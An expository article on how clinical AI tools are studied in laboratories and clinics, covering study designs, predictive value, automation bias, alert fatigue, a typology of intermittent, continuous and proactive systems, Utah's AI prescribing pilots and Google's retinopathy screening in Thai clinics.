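# How clinicians work with AI in everyday care and in laboratory studies: intermittent, continuous and proactive systems

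## How clinical AI is tested in the laboratory and in the clinic

Clinical AI is software that uses patterns learned from data to help health workers diagnose, monitor and treat patients, or to do some of their paperwork. Clinics use it to look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, mark polyps on live colonoscopy video, draft notes from recorded consultations, warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), flag abnormalities on scans and answer medical questions in ordinary language. Some systems run only on request, some analyze video or speech continuously, and some automatically send alerts.

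Developers usually begin by reporting how accurate the software is on its own, but clinicians who use accurate software do not necessarily become more accurate. Berkovsky and Coiera (2023), in *Moving beyond algorithmic accuracy to improving user interaction with clinical AI*, describe a chain of events between the use of an AI and its effect on patients. They find that most evaluations leave out one link in this chain, user interaction, which is how often and how well clinicians use the tool.

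Researchers study how clinicians work with AI in two settings. In a laboratory study, clinicians use AI on prepared cases or simulated patients, and their decisions don't affect anyone's care. In a field study, they use it while treating real patients. Laboratory studies are far more common. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI decision support, published between 2013 and 2025. Of these, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings and two in working clinics. In 12 of the 45, the researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a working AI. The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which probably removed some small field studies, so the true share of field studies may be higher than two in 45.

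The pattern is similar for language models. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 clinical studies of these models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these studies, 1,048 used real patient data, including 19 prospective randomised trials.

### The main study designs

| Design | What researchers do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette study | Give clinicians written cases, with or without AI advice | Whether the advice changes a decision when all else stays equal |
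| Reader study | Ask clinicians to read stored images with known diagnoses | How accurately people read with and without the software |
| Simulated consultation | Hire actors to play patients | How well a clinician or an AI takes a history and explains a plan |
| Silent trial | Run the AI on new patients and hide its output from the clinicians | Whether the model still works on live data |
| Pragmatic trial | Assign patients, clinicians or clinics at random to AI or usual care, under ordinary working conditions | Whether introducing the tool changes care |
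| Before-and-after study | Compare results before and after the tool arrives | Whether results changed, but not why |
| Difference-in-differences study | Compare that change with the change among clinicians or sites without the tool | How much of the change goes beyond the general trend |
| Log analysis | Count the actions that the software records | How often clinicians opened, followed or dismissed the AI, and how long they took |
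| Observation and interviews | Watch clinicians at work and ask them about it | Why they use, alter or ignore the tool |

Laboratory designs give researchers control. The two experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) used vignettes so that the researchers could vary one feature of the AI support at a time without exposing real patients to experimental care. For *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), the researchers invented both the clinical-trial results and the AI predictions so that doctors could not rely on prior knowledge of a real trial. They acknowledge that this control reduced ecological validity, the degree to which findings carry over to real settings. Money and time also affect the choice of design. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency decisions, 35 clinicians made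 816 decisions online. The researchers treat such experiments as a first look before in-person simulations, which clinicians can attend only if they are in the hospital.

Actors playing patients restore the conversation that a written case leaves out, but they have learned their part, whereas a real patient may never mention the symptom that matters most. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that simulated patients "do not withhold what they do not know to mention".

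A silent trial is the cheapest way to find out whether a model works on live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model, built at a Toronto children's hospital, that predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. The researchers first tested the model on a random fifth of the original images, where its AUROC was 0.90. The AUROC measures how reliably a model ranks sick cases above healthy ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). From August to December 2020 they ran the model on new patients, whom the clinical team treated as usual without seeing the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model classified essentially every kidney as obstructed.

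The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney. That raised the AUROC to 0.51. The team then found that the original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once they saved the new images as JPEGs too, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. No clinician had made a mistake, and a test on stored images would not have exposed the fault. A silent trial cannot show how clinicians respond to the predictions, since they never see them.

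The most convincing way to judge the effect of an AI system used by clinicians is a randomised trial. In 1967, the French trialists Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment can work under carefully controlled conditions, from pragmatic trials, which test whether it does work in routine practice. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* (Singer and Vincent, 2026) describes the PRECIS-2 scale, which scores nine features of a trial's design, such as who may enter and how strictly staff must follow the protocol, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic).

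Singer and Vincent criticise pragmatic trials. They point to three trials of blood-pressure targets, with nearly 4,000 patients in total, in which bedside staff mostly failed to keep patients at the assigned pressure. A finding of "no difference" in such a trial is weak evidence about the target itself. Trials of AI face the same problem. If clinicians seldom open the tool, a pragmatic trial measures the effect of offering it, which may be close to nothing however good the advice is. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool may want exactly that estimate, but a developer trying to improve it needs to know more.

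A doctor who uses AI with one patient may also learn from it and treat the next patient differently even without it, which makes it harder to compare care with and without AI. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, therefore lists designs that randomise whole facilities or that bring the tool to every site in stages (a stepped-wedge trial).

Many hospitals switch a tool on and compare the months before and after. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes these comparisons as open to confounding and good only for generating hypotheses, because staffing, season and patient mix also change. A difference-in-differences study removes part of this confounding. Suppose doctors who get an AI scribe cut their time on notes from 60 minutes a day to 50, while colleagues without one go from 60 to 56 over the same months. The estimated saving from the scribe is six minutes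 a day, the ten-minute fall minus the four-minute fall among colleagues without one. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the scribe, and doctors who volunteer for a new tool often differ from those who don't.

Interview studies do not always provide evidence from everyday care. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of clinicians' encounters with decision support, included 21 interview and observation studies. Of these, 12 concerned AI still in testing and only eight concerned AI that a clinic had put into use.

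### Why a good test can be wrong most of the time

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity stay roughly constant when a test moves from one group of patients to another, at least as a first approximation. Positive predictive value does not, because it also depends on prevalence, the proportion of the group that has the disease:

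PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In many reader studies, half the cases have the disease. Given 1,000 such cases, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 450 of the 500 sick patients and wrongly flag 50 of the 500 healthy ones. So 450 of its 500 positive results, or 90%, would be correct.

In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, the same system would flag 18 of the 20 sick patients in every 1,000, along with 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Of its 884 negative results, 882 would be correct, but only 18 of its 116 positive results (about 16%) would be, so a clinician responding to the alarms would usually find nothing wrong.

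Raising the sensitivity to 99% increases the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%, while raising the specificity to 99% increases it to 65%. For rare conditions, this share depends mostly on how seldom the system raises a false alarm. A developer who advertises only the share of disease caught therefore leaves out the measure that most affects what the tool is like to work with.

The retrained kidney model is an example from real patients. In its second silent trial, 75 of 711 kidneys were obstructed, and the model had 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity, so about one in five of its positive results was correct, despite the AUROC of 0.91.

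### What changes in the clinic

The rarity of a disease also affects how well people find it on images. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's routine breast screening. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers made up only about 1% of what the 14 radiologists saw. Nine months later, six of those radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

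Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that finding a cancer would change nothing for a patient. Evans and colleagues concede this, but say that a cleaner experiment is impossible because radiologists would notice if half the mammograms in a clinic showed cancer. They also argue that motivation, if it mattered, should have made the radiologists more careful with apparently real patients. The pattern also fits earlier laboratory work. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. A reader study with many cancers therefore overestimates both the accuracy of unaided readers and the reliability of the software's alarms,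 and nobody can tell in advance which overestimate will matter more when researchers compare the two.

Experiments can easily misrepresent time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment with 28 pathology experts, put a countdown on individual decisions. As the researchers acknowledge, pressure in a working pathology laboratory comes from the pile of specimens still waiting, and a pathologist can hurry through an easy one to leave time for a hard one. Experiments also rarely include interruptions, incomplete records or images from a badly adjusted machine, although the Toronto team's trouble with file formats shows that even a small change in the input can ruin a model's performance.

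Responsibility for patients may also affect how clinicians respond to AI. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) describes a breast cancer experiment in which clinicians had no patient in front of them, and lists the missing stress and high stakes among the study's limits. A doctor who must answer for a missed tumour may follow a doubtful alarm that a study participant would dismiss. It is equally possible that the doctor would dismiss an alarm the participant would follow, since the doctor must also answer for a needless biopsy.

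Participants in laboratory studies look at the AI's advice because the task requires it, but clinicians at work can choose not to open the tool. The usage rate, meaning the share of eligible visits, cases or alerts in which clinicians use the AI, therefore limits how much good the tool can do. Clinicians who open it only for puzzling cases may still get most of its benefit, even though they use it for a small fraction of their patients.

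Clinicians also change their habits over months of use, as they learn where a tool fails or stop checking it. The breast cancer experiment introduced clinicians to a new system in a short session, and its researchers warn that long-term use might look quite different.

### Trust, reliance and two ways they go wrong

Trust is a clinician's stated or felt confidence in an AI system. Reliance is whether the clinician follows, changes or ignores its output. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing decisions, and the two results may not match. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust one merely because it agrees with them.

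More reliance on AI is not always better. People can over-rely on AI by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of them recruited novices, so these studies provide little evidence about experienced professionals.

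The most common measure in the review by Jackson and colleagues is the rate at which clinicians agree with the AI, used in eight of the 18 studies of clinicians' actions. This rate does not distinguish a doctor whom the software persuaded from one who already held the same view. In seven studies, clinicians made a decision both before and after seeing the advice, and researchers counted the changes. Two of those studies used weight of advice, which runs from 0 when a person ignores the advice to 1 when the person adopts it in full. Clinics seldom record what the doctor thought before an alert appeared, so researchers can usually measure only agreement from clinic logs. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, which is necessary to find out whether trust leads to reliance and reliance to better decisions.

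Automation bias means accepting an automated suggestion without enough checking, including when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting types of error, commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a harmless shadow because the software marked it, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software left it unmarked. Checking everything would prevent both, but checking takes effort, known as the verification burden, and too much checking uses up the time the software was meant to save.

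The laboratory is well suited to studying automation bias because researchers there know the right answer and can plant wrong advice, which would be unethical with patients. But they also decide how often the advice is wrong, and a reader who sees an error in every fourth case is in a different situation from one who sees an error once a month. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were incorrect, but holds that the studies so far are too small or limited in design to establish how large or lasting such harms are in practice.

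Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts because many of them are false or useless. Five false alarms for every true one could easily cause it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used health-record data to test two possible mechanisms. One is overload, from too much work and too much effort spent sorting useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation through repeated exposure to the same alert. Fewer alerts overall would relieve overload, while reducing desensitisation would mean dealing with the particular alert that keeps recurring.

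Researchers often infer alert fatigue from override rates, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of conventional prescribing software, cites two university hospitals where doctors overrode 1,183 of 1,302 drug-allergy alerts (91%). Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some described dismissing alerts at once but still finding them useful as a quick prompt to think, while others were worn out by alerts they read with care. Override rates would count the useful prompts as failures and the exhausting alerts as successes. Newton and colleagues want clinicians' own accounts alongside the alert logs, which seems right, though interviews with 20 volunteers cannot show how common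 either experience is.

### Turchi and colleagues on the missing context

In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) describe a gap between laboratory and clinic that they came across by accident. Their study was designed to compare two interfaces for DoctOral-AI, a prototype that sorts photographs of mouth lesions into cancer, canker-sore-type ulcers and injuries. Ten dental specialists took part: three with less than two years of experience, four with five to ten years and three with more than 15. Each used both interfaces to assess stored images that expert pathologists had already classified. One interface displayed all the information at once, and the other revealed it in steps to encourage people to think for themselves before relying on the AI. The researchers recorded accuracy, weight of advice and a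 usability score, and then interviewed the participants.

With the stepwise version, weight of advice rose from 0.10 to 0.14, mostly among the novices, which was the opposite of the intended effect. One participant said the second system seemed to contain "a machine that thinks". With ten participants, a shift of that size is at most a hint of an effect, and Turchi and colleagues make no claim about it.

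The interviews were more informative. "We don't actually work this way," one senior clinician told the researchers, pointing out that the images didn't show whether the patient wore braces or smoked, or how old they were. Participants also expected to consult such a tool occasionally, for difficult cases, whereas the experiment had them work through one case after another. The researchers identified three mismatches between their study and practice. Clinical decisions unfold over time, with room to consult and reflect. Clinicians consider the whole patient and not only an image. They also judge a decision by its risks and uncertainties as well as its accuracy. Wekenborg and colleagues have proposed measuring clinicians' experience of the work, too.

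The paper's title makes a claim about a whole field of research, which one case study with ten participants cannot establish. Wider support comes from the works that Turchi and colleagues cite, including a warning by Zhang and colleagues that the uninterrupted series of decisions in common study designs may itself encourage over-reliance. It also comes from Jackson and colleagues' review of 45 studies, which included two working clinics.

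Researchers disagree about how to study decisions made with AI. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that even good measurements of trust, reliance and task accuracy miss some of the ways AI fails clinicians and some of the ways clinicians use it well. They want realistic settings and measures suited to each medical field. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) puts a clear task before a realistic one. It argues that any step from a controlled experiment to the real world "will always be a leap of faith", so experimenters should first make sure that they and their participants fully understand the artificial task, since even a realistic experiment would teach nothing if its task were unclear.

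Turchi and colleagues suggest adding the patient's age, smoking history and medication to the laboratory cases, even if the model reads only the image, so that clinicians can weigh the AI's answer against what they would normally know. This could supply the missing context while keeping the study controlled. It would not reproduce the pace of clinical work or months of repeated use, and to study those they recommend following clinicians over time in real practice.

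## Intermittent, continuous and proactive interaction

The dental specialists in Turchi and colleagues' study expected to consult an AI occasionally, on difficult cases, but the experiment showed them its advice on every image. The two situations differ in who initiates the advice and when, even if the advice itself is identical. Van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction*, use that difference to sort AI systems into three kinds. They discuss AI in general, from voice assistants to home lighting, and only two of their examples are medical.

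They define human-AI interaction as a person completing a task with an AI's support. This excludes software such as spam filters and step counters, which runs in the background without engaging anyone directly. They complain that researchers had mostly studied exchanges in which a person asks and a machine promptly answers, so designers had little guidance for building anything else.

| | Intermittent | Continuous | Proactive |
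|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' label | Dialogue | Commentary | Prescription |
| Who starts | The user | The user or the AI | The AI |
| What triggers the AI | An explicit cue, such as "Hey, Google" | Constant input, such as a video feed in which the software analyzes every frame | A change that meets a preset condition, such as a sensor detecting movement |
| Form of the response | An answer in a set format, such as the temperature in Berlin | A response alongside the input, such as a marker beside the video | A change to the surroundings, such as lights and music coming on when someone gets home |
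| What the user does next | Interprets the answer and perhaps asks again | Ignores the response or reacts, perhaps by altering the input | Possibly nothing, and the user may not know that the AI did anything |

An intermittent exchange is a dialogue in which the user and the AI take turns, and after answering, the AI does nothing until the user makes another request. One medical example is a pathology tool that finds older tissue samples resembling a patient's. The pathologist can refine the search over several rounds but has to start each one.

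In continuous interaction, the user keeps working while the AI comments. Van Berkel and colleagues imagine a driving simulator that coaches a learner. It would be unusable if the learner had to request help constantly, and if it took over the controls, the learner would never practise getting out of trouble. Their medical example is software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, using the video produced as the doctor moves the endoscope. Such systems can distract users, and Van Berkel and colleagues point to Clippy, the old Microsoft Office assistant, which irritated people by interrupting focused work.

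A proactive system assesses the situation itself and starts an action. The user may respond, notice and leave things alone, or never notice. The label "prescription" is awkward in medicine, and the category fits imperfectly there because most clinical software that starts unasked stops well short of acting. A sepsis warning, for example, appears without a request but leaves the blood tests and antibiotics to the staff. It depends entirely on a human response, which this definition treats as optional. A wider definition of "proactive" suits hospitals better, in which the AI either starts the exchange or acts without anyone asking.

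### Norman's action cycle

The division between intermittent, continuous and proactive interaction builds on a model of human action by Donald Norman, author of *The Design of Everyday Things*. His action cycle has seven stages: a person forms a goal, plans an action, specifies the steps, performs them, perceives the new state of the world, interprets it and compares it with the goal.

Norman's example is someone reading in an armchair at dusk. As the light fades, the reader forms the goal of getting more light and decides to switch on a lamp. The reader works out the movements, makes them, sees the room change, understands that the lamp is on and judges whether the page is legible. If it isn't, the cycle begins again with another goal, such as replacing the bulb. Asking a phone to stop the music follows the same stages, so Norman's model describes intermittent AI well.

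Now suppose the room has automatic lighting that detects the reader and the falling light and turns up the lamps. The system plans, specifies and performs the action, so the reader only has to perceive, interpret and judge the result. Van Berkel and colleagues call this shortened version a "reaction cycle". A reader who dislikes the result has to start a full action cycle to adjust the lamps or reprogram the system.

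This shortening does not always save effort. A doctor who receives an unrequested warning must work out what prompted it before judging whether it is right, whereas a doctor who orders a blood test already knows what question the result answers. Van Berkel and colleagues point out more generally that automation intended to reduce mental work can add to it when the interaction goes badly.

### Why continuous and proactive systems need separate study

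They give three reasons. First, people's mental models, their working ideas of how a machine behaves, come from machines that wait for instructions. Second, users will also form mental models of proactive and continuous systems, whether or not those models are correct. Third, a system that adapts to its user's behaviour is especially hard to understand. A clinician who assumes a patient is fine because a warning system has not raised an alert has formed a mental model of that system, and will be wrong whenever it misses a case.

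Consent and correction are also harder when a system acts first. A person who asks a question has chosen to receive an answer, and can ask again if the answer is poor. The designers of a proactive system have to guess what the user wants, and the user may first learn of the system from something it has already done. Van Berkel and colleagues leave open how that person should refuse the system or undo a mistake.

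Their remaining reason concerns explanations. Someone in the middle of a demanding task may not want to read why the AI made a suggestion. With proactive systems, it can be unclear who should get the explanation, since many of the people affected may be absent when the system acts. In a hospital, one such person could be a nurse who comes on shift an hour after an alert. They also expect trust to fall quickly in systems that seem to change arbitrarily. They argue all of this from examples and report no experiment.

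### A comparison with music

A small interview study from 2024 appears to be the only direct comparison of the three kinds of interaction. The researchers built three versions of a music application. In the intermittent version, users named their favourite genres and picked songs from matching playlists. The continuous version showed a map that placed similar songs close together, based on features such as tempo and loudness, and played a song when the pointer passed over it. The proactive version filmed the user's face with a webcam and played a matching song whenever it detected joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

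Twelve university students aged 19 to 27 tried all three versions in varying order, in individual sessions of about half an hour. They preferred the intermittent version for regular listening and felt most in control of it. They liked the map as a way to discover new music, but it needed their full attention, and some found it confusing. They were sceptical of the proactive version because, they said, facial expressions don't always show how people feel, and feelings don't determine which song someone wants to hear. Some started pulling faces to get the music they wanted, in effect giving the proactive system commands.

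The researchers concluded that intermittent systems suit tasks with a clear goal, that continuous systems suit exploration, and that designers should keep proactive systems for situations where the user doesn't need control. The study gives little support for any ranking, because it had only one prototype of each kind and the three differed in much more than who started the exchange. The map was also hardly continuous in the 2021 sense, since the software had arranged the songs in advance and did not comment on what the user was doing.

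The advice about proactive systems also transfers poorly to medicine. Listeners know when they want music, but a doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis won't ask a computer about it. A system that waits to be asked would be useless for the patients whom the doctor has overlooked. The main reason for a system to act unasked is that users miss things, and choosing songs doesn't test that situation.

### Other ways to divide the field

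*Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (Adibi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion among about ten clinicians and 20 computer scientists and AI researchers at a symposium in Vancouver in December 2024. The group distinguished ambient, passive and proactive systems. Ambient systems, such as AI scribes, work in the background while the clinician attends to the patient. Passive systems, such as chatbots, respond only when a clinician consults them. Proactive systems monitor the clinician's work and bring up information or recommendations.

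"Passive" in the Vancouver scheme is close to "intermittent", and the two senses of "proactive" overlap. "Ambient" differs from "continuous" because an ambient system stays out of the way, while polyp-marking software gives feedback as the doctor works. The Vancouver scheme has no obvious place for that software. The Vancouver group was more hopeful than van Berkel and colleagues about proactive support, which it described as helping clinicians without adding cognitive burden. Van Berkel and colleagues' warning about extra effort seems the safer starting point, given how often doctors dismiss drug-allergy alerts.

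*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, gives a finer classification. The researchers examined 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2013 and June 2023, and divided the experiments into 131 interaction sequences. They found seven recurring patterns, whose counts overlap because a sequence could contain more than one.

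| Pattern | What happens | All fields | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The AI's answer appears together with the case | 67 | 14 |
| AI-follow | The person makes a first judgement, then sees the AI's answer | 28 | 4 |
| Request-driven | The person has to ask for the answer or for supporting information | 25 | 4 |
| Secondary | The AI supplies something relevant, such as a risk level, but no direct answer | 16 | 7 |
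| User-guided adjustment | The person corrects or changes what the AI produced | 9 | 3 |
| Delegation | The person or the AI hands the decision to the other | 9 | 1 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for information step by step, then answers | 6 | 1 |

These patterns concern the order of events within a single decision, which the 2021 division largely leaves out. Each order can encourage a different bias. In AI-first designs, people may anchor on the AI's answer, keeping their own judgement close to it. AI-follow designs avoid some of this, but in one experiment cited in the review, participants rarely revised their first diagnosis when the AI disagreed, so people may simply defend an opinion they have already formed.

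The reviewers conclude that research has concentrated on turn-taking, as van Berkel and colleagues had complained. They classed only five of the articles as continuous interaction. Their counts provide little information about proactive systems, however, because they chose studies in which people knew about the AI and took an active part in the decision, which excludes any system whose users don't notice it.

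### Cases that fit badly

An AI scribe processes speech continuously during a visit but delivers its draft note only afterwards. The clinician then has to check the note against a conversation that has already ended, whereas a polyp marker appears while the doctor can still look at the same spot. Adibi and colleagues report that participants in the Vancouver discussion complained that occasional errors in these notes are very hard to spot, which is one reason clinicians find the tools less useful.

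Scan-reading software can be both proactive and intermittent. It is proactive in that it can start as soon as a scan arrives, without a request, but a radiologist who opens its result only when in doubt is using it intermittently. The Johns Hopkins patterns describe this better. The software is AI-first if its marks are on the image when the radiologist opens it, AI-follow if they appear after the radiologist's own reading, and request-driven if they appear on a click. Three hospitals could use the same product in these three ways, and the findings of a study at one might not apply to the others.

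In a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. An adult patient opens an app, verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes and, if appropriate, a prescription. It handles only mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

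ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the company plans to reduce physician supervision in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

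Whether the app is intermittent or proactive depends on who the user is. For the patient it is intermittent, because the patient makes a request and gets an answer. For the physician it is proactive, because the AI has reached a decision and the physician reacts to it. In the last stage, most prescriptions never reach a physician, who is then unaware of the AI's decisions. The pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), treats the patient as the user. It runs for 12 months, makes the company responsible for monitoring the system, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. But van Berkel and colleagues define interaction by the user's task, and prescribing has always been the clinician's task. Their scheme assumes one user and gives no way to choose between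 the patient and the physician.

A draft law that Utah's AI office posted in November 2026 avoids the problem by classifying systems according to when a clinician reviews the output. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides on it. A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before the provider's review. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review", in which a provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. Under these definitions, the acne app would seem to move through all three classes as the pilot advances, even if its software and the patient's experience stay the same.

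The 95% target also calls for caution. If the physicians see the AI's prescription before forming their own view (the AI-first pattern), anchoring may explain part of their agreement. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic recommends prescription renewals, has a similar weakness because the physicians judged from information the AI had gathered. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal recommendations in the first five months, and that in 97% of cases at least one of two reviewers found the renewal appropriate, but the sample was small. The physicians could more easily catch a bad inference from the information they were given than notice that the AI had failed to ask a question.

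### What a laboratory can reproduce

Laboratory studies can probably reproduce some kinds of interaction more fully than others. An intermittent exchange is short and has clear limits, so an experimenter can copy most of it: the case, the question, the answer and the decision. But when participants have to consult the AI on every case, the experiment leaves out the choice to ask, so it cannot show how often they would do so or for which patients.

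Continuous interaction is harder to reproduce in a laboratory because the user produces the AI's input. Doctors watching a recorded colonoscopy can see the AI's markers, but they cannot steer the endoscope back to a suspicious fold. The experiment also has to run at the speed of the original task, since a doctor who can pause the video has time to consider a marker that would otherwise appear only briefly.

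Proactive systems are the hardest to study realistically in a laboratory. They matter because they reach people who are busy with something else and aren't expecting them, but volunteers in a study of alerts expect alerts. A session of an hour or two is also too short to reproduce weeks in which most warnings turn out to be false. Researchers can't easily study people who don't know that the AI has acted if those people have just read a consent form describing it. The music study had a mild form of this problem. It acknowledges that the artificial setting affected the proactive version in particular, because participants could see that a camera was monitoring their expressions and performed for it.

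If this reasoning is right, laboratory results should carry over best for intermittent systems and worst for proactive ones. Nobody has tested that prediction directly, and other differences between systems, such as the image file formats that caused the Toronto kidney model to fail, could easily have a larger effect.

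## Eye screening in Thai clinics

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is an almost purely intermittent interaction. A nurse submits a photograph of a patient's eye, the software returns a grade, and the interaction ends until the next patient. If laboratory results carry over best for intermittent systems, they should carry over here. Google's software was indeed about as accurate in Thai clinics as on stored images, but it still caused problems there, mostly because it rejected some photographs without grading them.

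Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* notes that it can progress for years without symptoms, so health services look for it before patients complain. *AI technologies for detecting diabetic retinopathy*, a briefing from NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments, describes the usual procedure. A camera photographs the retina, normally once a year, and a trained screener checks the picture for changes. The disease runs from mild through moderate and severe to proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow. Macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, can appear at any stage. Retinopathy is "referable" if it is moderate or worse and "vision-threatening"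 if it is severe or worse. Patients with macular oedema are in both groups.

In Thailand's national programme, health workers who are not doctors take the retinal photographs. The health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes, but a 2017 report put coverage at around 50%, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients.

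*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses screened patients without the software. A nurse looked at each eye photograph first. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but not to judge its severity ("I don't know what to call it", one said), so a specialist elsewhere decided whether to refer the patient. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the answers took another week or two. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message, and replies occasionally came within hours but usually took days. MIT Technology Review reported waits of up to ten weeks. Google's software could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

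### Accuracy on stored photographs

Google had good reason to expect the software to work. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues reported that it detected referable retinopathy in stored photographs with 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites these figures as a starting point for the field. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test on 25,326 stored photographs from the Thai programme. The software reached 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity, according to a trial registry entry that MedPath reproduces.

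All 25,326 photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess. Researchers often choose to include only gradable images. Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, cite a review in which about 31 studies had left ungradable images out of their results. According to *From validation to public health impact* (2026), the pooled figures for 34 studies in real-world settings, 94% sensitivity and 89% specificity, also cover only gradable images. Such figures describe how well software reads the photographs it accepts, but clinics also have to deal with the ones it rejects.

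### Eight months in eleven clinics

Emma Beede, who studies how people use Google's products, describes the Thai fieldwork in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Over eight months, the team regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. The fieldwork ran alongside a study of the software's accuracy, in which the patients had agreed to take part.

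The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, which nurses often took in poor lighting while photographing dozens of patients an hour. Under the study's original rules, every rejected image led to a referral, so staff had to tell those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard on anyone who lacked a car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses found the rejections frustrating, especially when they believed the photograph showed no disease, and sometimes lost time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. A nurse inviting a patient into the study therefore had to weigh the chance of an answer within minutes against the chance of an unnecessary trip to a specialist.

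Slow internet caused longer waits. The software ran on remote servers, so nurses had to upload every image, and several clinics had poor connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients". Under the old procedure a specialist's answer could take weeks, but patients didn't have to wait for it at the clinic, as they did for the software's results.

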